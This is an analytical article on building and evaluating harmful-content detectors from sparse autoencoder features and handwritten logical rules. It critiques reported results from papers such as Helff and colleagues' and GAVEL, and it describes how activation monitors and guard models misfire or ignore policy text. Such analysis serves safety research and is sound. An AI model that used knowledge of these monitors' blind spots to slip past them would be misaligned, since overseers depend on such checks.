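These methods generally work only with far fewer features than an SAE has, so someone building a hate detector would have to shorten the list first. Ranking features one at a time, as flat methods do, can discard the same features that are missed when growing a tree. In the example with insults and praise, the relevant features are equally common in hateful and harmless texts, so they would all rank at the bottom. A sensible precaution is to add features for the parts of the definition by hand.

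### Depth and sample size

Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 5 can have up to 32. With 200 training texts, a tree that size would have about six texts per leaf on average. The scikit-learn documentation suggests starting with a depth of 3 and requiring at least five texts in every leaf. Bricken and colleagues tried several depths and chose 5 because it worked best on held-out data. Helff and colleagues also grew their trees to depth 5.

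Small leaves give unreliable probabilities. In the invented example, the leaf for demeaning claims without slurs has 15 hateful texts out of 21, or 71%. With so few texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 86%, so flagging these texts could be barely more accurate than tossing a coin.

The interval is also too optimistic if the algorithm chose D from thousands of features because it fit these texts well. Suppose a group has five hateful and five harmless texts, and a feature is active on each text with 50% probability, regardless of the label. The chance that it separates the two classes perfectly is 1 in 512, so among 1,000 such features, about two would do so by chance. Most SAE features are active much less often, which makes a perfect separation less likely, but a large dictionary has many more features to try.

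A regression on the same features can overfit too, but it estimates each weight from all the texts, whereas a tree chooses its lower splits from the few texts that reach them. Holding out part of the data makes it possible to check whether each split still separates the classes there.

### Different trees from almost the same data

Small changes in the data can change the whole tree. Suppose that in the invented example, Q is active only on texts with a slur and D only on texts without one. At the top of the tree, S has a Gini gain of 0.083 and Q has 0.073, so the algorithm splits on S first.

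Now suppose Q is also active on three of the harmless texts with neither a slur nor a demeaning claim. The gain for Q rises to 0.0835, just above the 0.0833 for S, so the algorithm splits on Q first. If it can use at least three levels, it arrives at the rule "if Q, harmless; otherwise hateful if S or D".

This rule labels all 200 texts the same way as the original tree. No weighted sum can express the original tree, but one can express this rule, which is equivalent to "(S or D) but not Q". Three texts therefore determine whether a researcher reading the tree concludes that the concept needs a relational representation. If the new tree is limited to two levels, it has no room for D, and its balanced accuracy falls to 85%.

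The textbook notebook *Chapter 6* retrains a scikit-learn tree on the same data with a different random seed and notes that the new tree may be very different.

*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) attributes this instability to the large number of different trees with similar accuracy. Its example is a doctor whose decision tree changes noticeably after the hospital adds new patients' data. A moderation team that regularly retrains a hate detector could have the same problem. The new tree might be just as accurate, but the team would have trouble explaining why the reasons for its decisions had changed.

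One way to measure the difference between two trees is to match their paths. Two paths are close if they cover similar ranges of the features and end in the same label, regardless of the order of the tests. This measure is stricter than checking whether two trees make the same predictions. The two trees for slurs and quotations give the same label to every text in the example, but they share only one path, the one for slurs without quotations.

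Bertsimas and Digalakis then developed a way to favor trees that change little when more data arrive. In six medical applications, this made the trees 38% more stable on average but reduced their predictive power by 4.6%. That trade-off may not be worthwhile for someone who only needs a detector, but someone who uses the tree as evidence about a concept should care a great deal about whether its structure is stable.

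Another approach is to compute all the trees that are nearly as good as the best one, known as the Rashomon set. Arslan and colleagues score each tree with this formula, where lower is better:

score = share of texts misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The original tree for slurs and quotations misclassifies 21 of 200 texts and has four leaves. If λ is 0.02, its score is 0.105 + 0.08 = 0.185. If this is the best possible score, a Rashomon set with a tolerance of 3% includes every tree with a score of up to 0.1906, and therefore every four-leaf tree that misclassifies at most 22 texts.

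Even with only ten features and a depth of four, one of these sets can contain more than a trillion trees. Computing a set used to be very slow, but *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that finds nearly all of its trees much faster. On a dataset with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, compared with more than 34 hours for Arslan and colleagues' method.

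People can use knowledge that isn't in the training data to choose from a list of good trees. In the example, they could choose a tree that treats quoted demeaning claims the same way with or without a slur. The list can also help when a single tree misleadingly suggests that the concept needs conditions. If some of the equally good trees are equivalent to weighted sums, the data don't show that it needs them.

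### Two examples with real features

Bricken and colleagues show a simplified tree with three features, which respond to dangerous or contagious pathogens, ways of turning a substance into an aerosol, and ways of keeping a pathogen viable. A person can understand the tree almost at a glance, although their trees were less accurate than logistic regression on the same features. All three features seem to indicate harm, so the tree may not contain an exception like the one for quotations.

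In an exploratory post without systematic benchmarks, the company Variance described a tree for specific violent threats, built on SAE features from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The tree illustrates how a moderation policy might become a series of tests, but it isn't evidence that a tree works better than a sum. If "specific" means that a threat names a target, the concept combines violence with a target, which a sum of two on-off features can express.

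The features came from a dictionary by the interpretability company Goodfire, whose documentation also recommends building decision trees from SAE features and uses positive and negative financial news as an example. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features from its dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, including both harmful features and ones that were never active. In the models it worked with, most of the harmful features involved graphic descriptions of criminal content, so some of the most useful features for detecting violent threats may be missing. According to an update to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company had deprecated its SAE demo and API by February 2026, so anyone who built a detector on them would need another way to compute the features.

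## What a comparison on fourteen kinds of harm found

Helff and colleagues compared flat and relational representations using the same language model, SAE and texts for both. For each of 14 kinds of harmful content, they built one detector from a single feature, one from a sum of up to five features, and one from a decision tree. The trees averaged 83.0% balanced accuracy, the sums 79.2% and the single features 73.4%. But on hate speech, their own example of a concept that needs a tree, the tree scored lowest of the three.

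### The texts and their labels

Each text is a question followed by a language model's answer. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took most of the questions from earlier attempts to provoke chatbots into harmful replies and generated the answers with Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. The questions average 14 words and the answers 61. More than 70 crowdworkers then decided which of 14 harm categories each pair belonged to. A pair can belong to several categories, and it counts as safe only if it belongs to none.

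The crowdworkers judged the question and answer together, so the label can depend on how the answer responds to an insult in the question. For example, if someone asks why Danes are so stupid, the pair is safe if the answer objects and unsafe if it agrees.

The hate category is broader than the definitions from the United Nations, Meta and HateCheck. It covers hostility toward people because of characteristics such as race or religion, and also vulgar or offensive language in general, so an answer full of swear words can count even if it attacks nobody. Stereotypes and prejudice belong to a separate discrimination category, so hateful content in the usual sense falls partly under each. The two categories have a correlation of 0.408.

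The labels are also noisy. The test set probably comes from the smaller version of the dataset, which has 30,207 pairs, because a tenth of that is about 3,000. Only one crowdworker labeled each pair in that version. In the larger version, where pairs had several labels, crowdworkers agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.7% of the time. If they make independent mistakes at the same rate, about 10% of the labels are wrong, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A perfect detector would then match only about 90% of the labels. The error rate must vary by category, though, because some detectors scored above 94%.

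Agreement was even lower when Ji and colleagues initially asked crowdworkers to judge safety directly. It rose by about 15% when the crowdworkers went through the 14 categories before judging safety. So splitting a vague concept into parts helped people label it more consistently, but it may or may not help a detector.

### Four detectors for each category

The language model was Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE, from the research group EleutherAI, read the activations after layer 23 and had about 262,000 features. Helff and colleagues used about 3,700 texts for training and 3,000 for testing. They compared four detectors:

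- Plain SAE readout: the feature that was most strongly active in the training examples.
- Selected feature: the feature with the largest difference in mean strength, with an automatic threshold.
- Sum: a weighted sum of up to five features, selected in the same way, with one threshold.
- Tree: a decision tree of depth 5.

The plain readout is a weak baseline. A feature that responds to questions, for example, could be the strongest one on hateful texts and just as strong on harmless ones.

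The experiment also used 14 logical rules, such as "if hate, then unsafe". Any one category is enough to make a text unsafe, and no rule combines two categories. The experiment therefore tests how well each representation detects a concept, and provides little evidence about logical reasoning.

Ji and colleagues have some evidence that harm in one category should be enough to penalize an answer. They trained Alpaca-7B to avoid harmful answers, using 14 classifiers that each estimated the probability of one kind of harm. Using the highest of the 14 probabilities as the penalty worked better than using their mean. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original's on harmlessness 64.5% of the time when the penalty was the highest probability, and 59.1% when it was the mean.

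### What counts as a negative example

Balanced accuracy depends on which texts are used as negatives, and the paper doesn't specify this. For hate, the negatives could be all the texts that crowdworkers didn't label as hate, including violent threats and drug recipes, or only the safe texts.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are hateful, 473 are harmful in other ways and 427 are safe. This matches the share of safe texts in the smaller version of BeaverTails. Now take a detector that flags every harmful text of any kind:

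| Negatives | Hateful texts caught | Negatives passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe texts only | 100% | 427 of 427 | 100% |
| All texts without the hate label | 100% | 427 of 900 | 73.7% |

The 26-point difference is larger than the average difference between the plain readout and the tree. It is also unclear what the results measure, because the paper describes them as showing whether the "unsafe" concept activates correctly, but its table lists the categories separately. If activating "unsafe" through any category counted, a hateful text that only the violence detector flagged would count as a success in the hate category.

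All four detectors were presumably tested on the same negatives, so comparing their scores is safer than relying on any one score by itself. The choice of negatives could still affect which detector scores highest. If all the negatives are safe, a tree's ability to distinguish hate from other harms does not improve its score.

### Results by category

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The last column shows how many points the tree gained or lost compared with the sum.

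| Category | Plain readout | Selected feature | Sum | Tree | Tree minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, organized crime | 52.2 | 52.2 | 72.4 | 86.0 | +13.6 |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | 50.7 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 62.0 | +10.9 |
| Self-harm | 73.6 | 79.5 | 78.9 | 89.5 | +10.6 |
| Drugs, weapons, banned substances | 61.1 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 91.8 | +10.1 |
| Violence, incitement | 51.5 | 55.6 | 72.5 | 78.0 | +5.5 |
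| Discrimination, stereotypes | 52.2 | 76.2 | 79.8 | 84.9 | +5.1 |
| Controversial topics, politics | 53.6 | 66.1 | 76.5 | 81.2 | +4.7 |
| Financial and property crime | 63.0 | 80.6 | 81.7 | 85.6 | +3.9 |
| Animal abuse | 64.3 | 85.8 | 92.7 | 94.7 | +2.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.2 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | +1.2 |
| Child abuse | 57.4 | 91.3 | 95.3 | 94.4 | −0.9 |
| Non-violent unethical behavior | 51.2 | 59.3 | 66.3 | 64.8 | −1.5 |
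| Privacy violation | 58.5 | 85.1 | 89.3 | 86.8 | −2.5 |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 52.9 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 70.7 | −9.0 |
| Average | 57.9 | 73.4 | 79.2 | 83.0 | +3.8 |

On average, the tree scored 25.1 points higher than the plain readout. That improvement has three parts:

- 15.5 points from choosing a better feature and threshold
- 5.8 points from adding more features
- 3.8 points from replacing the sum with a tree

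More than 60% of the improvement therefore comes from using a single feature well. The experiment doesn't show how much of this is due to the feature and how much to the threshold. Only the last 3.8 points are relevant to the choice between flat and relational representations.

The benefit of adding features varied widely. Terrorism gained 20.2 points and violence 16.9, together almost half of the total. Self-harm, sexual content and misinformation lost a fraction of a point.

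The tree beat the sum in ten of the 14 categories. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because if each category were a coin toss, one of the two methods would win at least ten about 18% of the time.

Some of the differences are also small enough to be noise. The table gives one number per detector and category, with no margin of error. If a category has 30 positive examples in the test set and a detector catches 80% of them, the 95% margin on that share is about 14 points either way, or 7 points of balanced accuracy. Ji and colleagues count child abuse and animal abuse among the underrepresented categories, so the differences of 0.9 and 2.0 points there mean little.

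### The tree's scores and gains disagree

The paper prints each score with its gain over the plain readout. The gains match the scores for the selected feature and the sum, but not for the tree, where they are inconsistent in all 14 categories. On hate, the plain readout scored 52.9% and the tree's printed gain is 23.7 points, which implies a score of 76.6%, but the printed score is 70.7%. Helff and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and its latest version still contains the mismatch.

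The tree's 14 printed scores and 14 printed gains both match their printed averages, 83.0% and 25.2 points, so the averages don't show which numbers are correct. The gains may compare the tree with a separate run of the plain readout, in which case the printed scores would be correct. Subtracting the gains from the scores suggests that this run would have averaged 57.8%, almost the same as the printed 57.9%, but with different results in individual categories.

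The overall conclusion barely depends on the answer, but the results for hateful content do:

| | Using the printed scores | Using the printed gains |
|---|---|---|
| Tree's average | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| Categories in which the tree beats the sum | 10 | 11 |
| Tree on hate | 70.7% | 76.6% |
| Tree minus sum on hate | −9.0 | −3.1 |
| Tree minus selected feature on hate | −4.1 | +1.8 |
| Tree minus sum on discrimination | +5.1 | +0.6 |

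The sum beats the tree on hate whether the gap is 9.0 points or 3.1. If 300 of the 3,000 test texts were hateful, each detector's balanced accuracy would have a margin of error of about ±2.5 points. Chance could then plausibly explain the smaller gap, but probably not the larger one.

### Up to 31 features against five

A tree of depth 5 can have up to 31 tests (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), each on a different feature, while the sum has at most five features. The tree can therefore respond to many more kinds of content, even though each text passes through at most five tests.

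This matters because many of the categories are collections of separate topics. The instructions for crowdworkers list marijuana, homemade firearms, dangerous chemicals and ivory under drugs and weapons. Under terrorism and organized crime, they list bombings, human trafficking and the sale of organs. A detector for such a category needs features for many topics but not relations between them, because any one topic is enough. A sum of 31 on-off features could also detect the category.

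The tree's large gains on these two categories, 10.1 and 13.6 points, may therefore come mostly from having more features. That explanation works less well for self-harm, because it is a narrower subject and the tree still gained 10.6 points.

The number of features isn't the only difference between the two detectors:

| | Sum | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Features | up to 5 | up to 31 |
| Thresholds | 1 | up to 31 |
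| Can a feature count against the concept? | no | yes |
| Can the effect of one feature depend on another? | no | yes |

Only the last row is about relations. Logistic regression on the tree's own binary features would match the tree in the first three rows and still be flat. The results include neither this regression nor a linear probe on the raw activations. The 3.8 points therefore measure the combined effect of all four differences, and relations could account for most of it or none.

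Limiting the tree's depth would also make the comparison fairer. A tree of depth 2 uses at most three features, and one of depth 3 at most seven. If a tree that small still beat the sum of five features, the number of features would be a much less likely explanation for the tree's advantage.

### Why the tree may have done badly on hate

Helff and colleagues discuss two other weak categories but not hate, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

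The tree may have done worse than the sum because the category consists of many weak cues, such as swearing, contempt and hostility, which a sum can combine more efficiently than a tree can. This can't explain why the tree would do worse than a single feature, because a tree can copy a single-feature detector by making only one test. If 70.7% is the correct score, something probably went wrong in training the tree or in applying it to whole texts.

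Overfitting is one possible explanation. If a tenth of the 3,700 training texts were hateful, a tree with 32 leaves would have about 12 hateful texts per leaf, and some of its lower tests would probably reflect chance patterns in the data. But a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the trees for animal abuse and child abuse scored above 94% with fewer examples than most categories have. Those categories may have such clear features that a few tests are enough.

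It is also unclear whether the safety experiment pooled features before or after applying the tree. The paper's equations apply the tree to each token and then average the resulting probabilities over the text, but its description of the experiment mentions 32 features per sentence, which suggests that pooling came first. If the experiment followed the equations, the tree could only combine features that were active on the same token. An insult on one word and a stereotype five words later would then count as a combination only if some token's features reflected both.

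The format of the texts makes hate harder for every detector to identify. When the question contains an insult, the text is safe if the answer objects to it and unsafe if the answer agrees. Pooled features don't show whether a word came from the question or the answer, so a tree with the rule "insult, unless there is an objection" would also pass an answer that repeats the insult and objects to something else.

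The discrimination category covers the demeaning stereotypes in Helff and colleagues' sketch of hate. The tree beat the sum there by 5.1 points according to the scores, or 0.6 according to the gains. A detector for hateful content in Meta's sense would need parts of both categories, and the experiment has no results for that combination. It does show that a tree isn't always better for a concept that people describe in relational terms.

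### Misinformation and unethical behavior

No method did well on misinformation or non-violent unethical behavior, where the best scores were 62.0% and 66.3%. Helff and colleagues attribute the low scores to the SAE's dictionary. They think it has no features that match these concepts well, because the plain readout was close to chance on both.

The plain readout is poor evidence for that conclusion because it was also close to chance on terrorism, at 52.2%, where the tree reached 86.0% using the same dictionary. The failure of the other methods is better evidence. On misinformation, choosing the best feature and then adding more raised the score by less than half a point.

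The definition of misinformation helps explain why. An answer belongs to the category if it is false or misleading and concerns ethics, law or safety. In one example from the crowdworkers' instructions, an answer about a made-up Ukrainian election on January 6, 2021 counts as safe because the error endangers nobody. In another, an answer with the claim that 4,000 milligrams of salt is safe to eat as long as other sources are under control counts as unsafe. Features for salt and health would also be active on a correct answer to the same question. To tell the correct answer from the false one, a detector needs a feature that tracks whether the answer is true, and no arrangement of topic features can replace it.

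Unethical behavior has a different problem because its instructions share little vocabulary. They include lying, bullying, plagiarism, nuisance calls and artificially raising prices, so five features could easily miss most of them. The tree could use up to 31 features but still scored 1.5 points below the sum. The category also overlaps with others. Ji and colleagues found a notable correlation between non-violent unethical behavior and violence, because the violence category includes helping with crimes that involve no physical force. If texts from other categories served as negatives, many would have closely resembled the positives.

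The SAE may have no feature for the missing information, or the feature may exist but rank below the 32 that the detectors kept. It is also possible that the activations after layer 23 don't contain the information. A linear probe on those activations would help distinguish these cases. If the probe scored well on misinformation, the activations would contain the information, and either the SAE or the feature selection would have lost it. If the probe scored close to chance, as the detectors did, a better SAE for the same layer would be unlikely to help.

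## Writing the relation by hand as a logical rule

A decision tree learns its conditions from labeled texts, so some of them may reflect chance or the annotators' habits. A person can instead write the conditions by hand. A detector finds simple elements, such as a threat or a mention of an ethnic group, and the handwritten rule then combines them. This needs no labeled examples of the whole concept, but whoever writes the rule has to think of every condition, including the exceptions.

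### From feature strengths to true or false

Helff and colleagues designed their system for such rules. It compares each concept's score with a threshold, which turns the concept into a statement that is either true or false. Users then write rules with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", for example:

Bridge and San Francisco and USA → Golden Gate Bridge

The system applies the rules by forward chaining. It starts with the concepts it has detected, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are true, and repeats this until nothing new follows. It can therefore find the Golden Gate Bridge even if the SAE has no feature for it. This rule is too broad, though, because the Bay Bridge is also in San Francisco.

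Forward chaining can build a concept in stages. Here are three invented rules for hateful content:

1. slur → insult
2. insult or threat → attack
3. attack and protected group → hateful

When a text contains a slur and mentions a protected group, the system adds "insult", then "attack", then "hateful". The first rule also compensates for an insult feature that misses slurs.

The order in which the system applies rules matters when a rule contains "not". Suppose the last rule, which derives "hateful", also requires "not quoted", and another rule derives "quoted". If the system applies the "hateful" rule first, it can label a quoted text hateful, and it never withdraws the label because forward chaining only adds conclusions. The system therefore has to finish deriving "quoted" before it applies any rule that contains "not quoted".

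Plain logical rules also ignore order. In the puzzles about trains painted in flag colors, the rule for France is "blue and white and red" and the rule for the Netherlands is "red and white and blue", which are logically identical. With Gemma 2 9B, the system still named both countries correctly at least 95% of the time when the text named the colors, so the software must track order in some way that the written rules don't show.

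### Logic puzzles with invented words

The most striking results for this system come from PrOntoQA, whose puzzles use invented words so that a model can't rely on facts it has memorized. Each puzzle lists some rules and facts, then asks whether a statement is true. In one of them, Alex is a lempus, and the question is whether Alex is not fast. The answer takes five steps:

lempus → vumpus → shumpus → impus → zumpus → not fast

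The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get 50%.

| System | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with written rules and a solver | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step, four attempts combined | 92.4 | 83.2 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 74.4 | 66.4 |

The comparison is unequal because the language models had to read the rules as text, while the solver received them in symbolic form, such as "lempus → vumpus". The system only had to detect the concepts in the question, let the solver find the answer, and push the language model toward saying "True" or "False" by changing its activations. The system's accuracy doesn't fall with the number of steps because a solver makes no more mistakes on a long chain than on a short one.

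Helff and colleagues also gave the chat version of Llama the same rules, written as a Python dictionary. It scored 50.6% on five-step puzzles, compared with 58.5% when the rules were in ordinary text, so the format probably made the task harder. A more useful baseline would match the words in the question directly to the solver's symbols. Each invented word has a fixed meaning within a puzzle, so this might solve nearly all the puzzles without reading any activations.

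The last stage, pushing the model toward the answer, is sensitive to the steering strength. With the same logic, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on five-step puzzles was 93.7% at a strength of 0.4, but only about 34% at 0.2 and 35% at 0.6.

ProverQA uses more natural language and has a third possible answer, "uncertain". On its hardest puzzles, the solver raised Llama's accuracy from 36.8% to 70.8%. Here too, the solver received the background facts and rules in symbolic form.

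These results show that a solver can work with concepts read from activations, but they don't show that a written rule is a good way to define hate. The rules in the experiment on 14 kinds of harm don't show it either, because each has only one condition.

### GAVEL's 23 elements

GAVEL, which Rozenfeld and colleagues published in January 2026, tests rules that combine several conditions. It monitors a chatbot during a conversation and looks for 23 elements:

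- seven instructions to the user, such as clicking a link or sending money
- three tasks, such as creating content
- six behaviors, such as threatening someone
- seven topics, such as taxes or ethnoracial identity

A small neural network, rather than an SAE, detects these elements. As with a guided SAE, someone decided in advance what to detect and supplied examples. GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts for each element. The team asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its attention outputs as it wrote. One part of a layer computes an attention output for each token by drawing on the tokens before it. The network learned to turn these outputs into 23 probabilities, one per element, for every token.

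How well the racism rule works depends heavily on which activations the detector is trained on. It caught 100% of racist conversations with a detector trained on attention outputs, but only 31% with one trained on activations from inside the MLP, another part of each layer.

Training treats each example as positive for one element and negative for the other 22. A hateful sentence about an ethnic group would therefore count as a negative example of ethnoracial identity if it came from the hate speech set. This could teach the detector to miss the combination that the racism rule requires. In practice, the detector still found overlapping elements, and 54% of the misuse conversations it caught had tokens with several elements active at once.

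An element counts as present if its probability exceeds a threshold on any token in a chosen window, which amounts to max pooling over the window. In most of the experiments, the window was the whole conversation.

### The racism rule

Written out in full, GAVEL's rule for racist content is:

creating content and ethnoracial identity and (threatening or spreading hate speech)

Here are some invented cases, assuming that the detector identifies every element correctly:

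| What the chatbot does | Creating content | Ethnoracial identity | Threat or hate speech | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a post calling Danes stupid | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Answers a question about Danish history | no | yes | no | no |
| Calls Danes stupid in a short reply | no | yes | yes | no |
| Writes a travel guide to Denmark, then insults dentists | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Writes a lesson about a poster that called Danes stupid | yes | yes | unclear | unclear |

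The short reply passes because "creating content" means producing something structured, such as a post or a report. The travel guide is a false alarm because the rule checks only that each element occurs somewhere in the conversation.

The rule combines "spreading hate speech", which Rozenfeld and colleagues define as abusive, hostile or demeaning language against individuals or groups, with a requirement that the conversation involve ethnicity, nationality or race. It doesn't break "spreading hate speech" into smaller parts, so whether a quoted insult counts depends entirely on the detector for that element. The rule for anti-LGBTQ content is the same except that it replaces ethnoracial identity with LGBTQ topics.

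GAVEL's rule language includes "not", so a user could add an exception for quotations. But none of the nine rules in the paper uses it, so the experiments don't test exceptions.

### How well the rules worked

For each of nine kinds of misuse, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. The team used 50 of the misuse conversations to set thresholds. They compared GAVEL with a classifier that learned the nine categories directly from attention outputs, without separate elements. These are some of the results on the language model Mistral-7B:

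| Category | Balanced accuracy, classifier | Balanced accuracy, GAVEL | False positives, classifier | False positives, GAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 95% | 99% | 2% | 0% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 98% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Phishing | 82% | 97% | 35% | 0% |
| Election propaganda | 75% | 98% | 12% | 2% |
| Average of all nine | 92% | 96% | 7% | under 1% |

Most of the classifier's false positives come from phishing and elections. In the other seven categories, its false positive rate averages 2.3%. The classifier also seems to have been at a disadvantage because it trained on 9,000 misuse conversations and apparently no harmless ones, so it learned to tell phishing from racism but not from ordinary email. GAVEL's detector didn't train on harmless conversations either, but a classifier trained on them would be a stronger baseline.

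The racism test was probably easy. OpenAI's moderation tool, which reads only the text, also had a balanced accuracy of 99% and no false positives. The harmless conversations in this category included cultural and historical questions about ethnic groups. The hate speech element alone might reject all of these conversations, so the result doesn't show that the rest of the rule helped. GAVEL's false positive rate on racism was 2% and 9% in two other experiments in the paper, and the reason for the difference isn't clear.

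The elections rule's false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless conversations it is tested on. The rule flags any conversation with both content creation and electoral politics, so it would flag a neutral voter guide. GAVEL flagged only 2% of the harmless conversations about elections, presumably because few of them asked for written content.

GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, so the detector may have learned how GPT-4.1 writes threats and hate speech rather than how people do. Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested GAVEL on ToxiGen, an outside dataset of hate speech that is often implicit. An automated tool wrote the elements and rules for this test. GAVEL caught 91% of the statements about ethnic and racial groups and 98% of the homophobic ones. These rates don't account for false alarms, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

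GAVEL wrongly flagged more ordinary conversations than the classifier did. It flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of chats with an AI assistant, and 0.8% from DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. The classifier flagged 3% and 0%, respectively. An operator who screens mostly harmless chats might care more about these rates than about the near-zero average in the main test.

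### How false alarms add up

The nine rules could together reach a rate of 8.8% without any single rule being very inaccurate. If each rule flagged 1% of harmless conversations, independently of the others, together they would flag 8.6%.

Long conversations make the problem worse. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a formula for a detector that gets n independent chances to make a false alarm, each with probability p:

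chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and ten chances, the formula gives 40%. It doesn't apply directly to GAVEL, because neighboring tokens are far from independent. But when a single token is enough for an element to count as present, longer conversations still create more chances for an error.

Each "and" in a rule reduces the false alarms these errors cause, and each "or" increases them. Suppose each element is falsely detected in 20% of harmless conversations, independently of the others. At least one of "threatening" and "spreading hate speech" is then falsely detected in 36% of them. The racism rule also requires two other elements, so it gives a false alarm in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.36 = 1.4% of harmless conversations. The rule for romance scams has an "or" with eight options and another with two, and its rate would be 6%.

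A shorter window would reduce false alarms like the one about the travel guide and the dentists, but would also miss cases where the elements are far apart. Checking thresholds on new conversations is also important. In one of Gao's experiments on activation monitors for AI agents, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data.

### Eight of the nine rules are weighted sums

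The racism rule looks relational, but it is equivalent to a weighted sum of on-off elements:

2 × creating content + 2 × ethnoracial identity + threatening + hate speech ≥ 5

The total is at least 5 when the first two elements and at least one of the last two are present, and at most 4 otherwise. The sum therefore always gives the same answer as the rule. Similar sums exist for seven of the other eight rules.

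The exception is the rule for romance scams:

emotional engagement and (any of seven instructions, or payment tools) and (building trust or posing as a human)

No weighted sum of these elements can express the romance scam rule, for the same reason as in the earlier example about slurs and calls for violence. But forward chaining can build it from simpler rules, each of which is a weighted sum. One rule turns the instructions and payment tools into "request", another turns building trust and posing as a human into "false closeness", and a third requires both of these and emotional engagement. GAVEL's balanced accuracy on romance scams was 100%, but the classifier already had 98%, so even this category provides little evidence that the relation matters for detection.

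GAVEL can also give a rule a confidence score instead of a yes or no. For a rule that joins k elements with "and", the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

If two elements have a probability of 0.9 and the third has 0.1, the score is 0.43, while an ordinary average would be 0.63. One missing element therefore lowers the score sharply. The score is still close to a flat representation, because its logarithm is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities.

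### Reading and revising a rule

The main advantage of writing the racism rule in words is that people can understand it and change it easily. Suppose a moderation team wants to add dehumanization as a third alternative to threats and hate speech. They only need to add "or dehumanizing" to the written rule. If they gave the new element a weight of 1 in the weighted sum, creating content, threatening, hate speech and dehumanizing would add up to 5, so the detector would flag a conversation that never mentions an ethnic group. The team would have to change other weights too, for example by giving creating content and mentioning an ethnic group weights of 3, keeping the rest at 1, and setting the threshold to 7.

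A change to a hand-written rule also takes effect reliably, which isn't always true of detectors that receive a policy as text. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested activation probes and guard models, which are classifiers that screen what a language model reads or writes. Deleting or replacing the policy didn't change their accuracy, as expected for the guards that never receive it. One guard that did receive the policy named the relevant clause correctly 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdicts barely changed when the team swapped that clause for one that permitted the behavior. Models that reasoned step by step did respond to the policy.

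Editing a rule doesn't change what its elements detect, though. When Meta removed "I hate" from its list of banned expressions, a team using GAVEL would have had to retrain the "spreading hate speech" element on new examples. The exception for the history lesson would need a new element for quoting or reporting, with its own examples. But the team could drop "creating content" from the racism rule immediately, and the rule would then catch the short reply about Danes.

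## Representing who does what to whom

GAVEL's racism rule flags a travel guide to Denmark that ends with an insult to dentists, because it checks only that each element occurs somewhere in the conversation. Sums and trees have the same problem when they read features pooled over a text. Consider two pairs of sentences:

- "The mayor despises the immigrants." / "The immigrants despise the mayor."
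- "'Danes are stupid,' says the mayor, and he is wrong." / "'He is wrong,' says the mayor, and Danes are stupid."

The sentences in each pair use the same words, apart from one verb ending. Reversing the first sentence changes the target of the contempt. In the second pair, one writer rejects the insult and the other endorses it.

If the dictionary has features only for concepts such as the mayor, the immigrants, Danes and contempt, both sentences in a pair can have the same pooled code. A sum, a tree and a handwritten rule then each flag both sentences or neither, so each has a balanced accuracy of exactly 50% on a test made of such pairs, however many conditions it uses.

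Keeping the tokens in order helps only a little. A rule that matches a group after a verb of contempt separates the first pair but misses "The immigrants are despised by the mayor." A detector needs a feature that represents the group's role, such as one that is active when immigrants are the target of contempt.

The language model has to record a word's role first, and it can't always do so in that word's activation. In "The immigrants despise the mayor," the activation for "immigrants" can't reflect the verb, which comes later, so the role can appear only on a later token.

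### Using matrices to keep roles apart

Wattenberg and Viégas describe several ways a network could record roles. Adding two vectors represents a set, which has no order. To represent an ordered pair, a network can first transform each vector with a matrix of its own:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the vector for the attacker, y is the vector for the target, and A and B are fixed matrices. Suppose the mayor's vector is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the immigrants' vector is (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A leave a vector unchanged, and let B swap its first two numbers with its last two.

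| Sentence | Plain sum | Ax + By |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor despises the immigrants | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| The immigrants despise the mayor | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The direction (0, 0, 0, 1) now stands for immigrants as the target. Its dot product with r is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second, so a single feature is enough to distinguish them. A flat representation can therefore represent roles if the dictionary contains directions for them.

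In this example, each role has its own two dimensions. In a real network, the roles could overlap. If A and B are random rotations of a space with 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of a concept's directions in the two roles is typically only about 0.016. However, every concept needs two directions instead of one, which increases interference.

The same method can represent nested statements. If M₁ marks the subject of a statement and M₂ marks what is said about it, then "Danes are stupid" is M₁Danes + M₂stupid. Putting that statement inside "The mayor says that …" gives:

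M₁mayor + M₂M₁Danes + M₂M₂stupid

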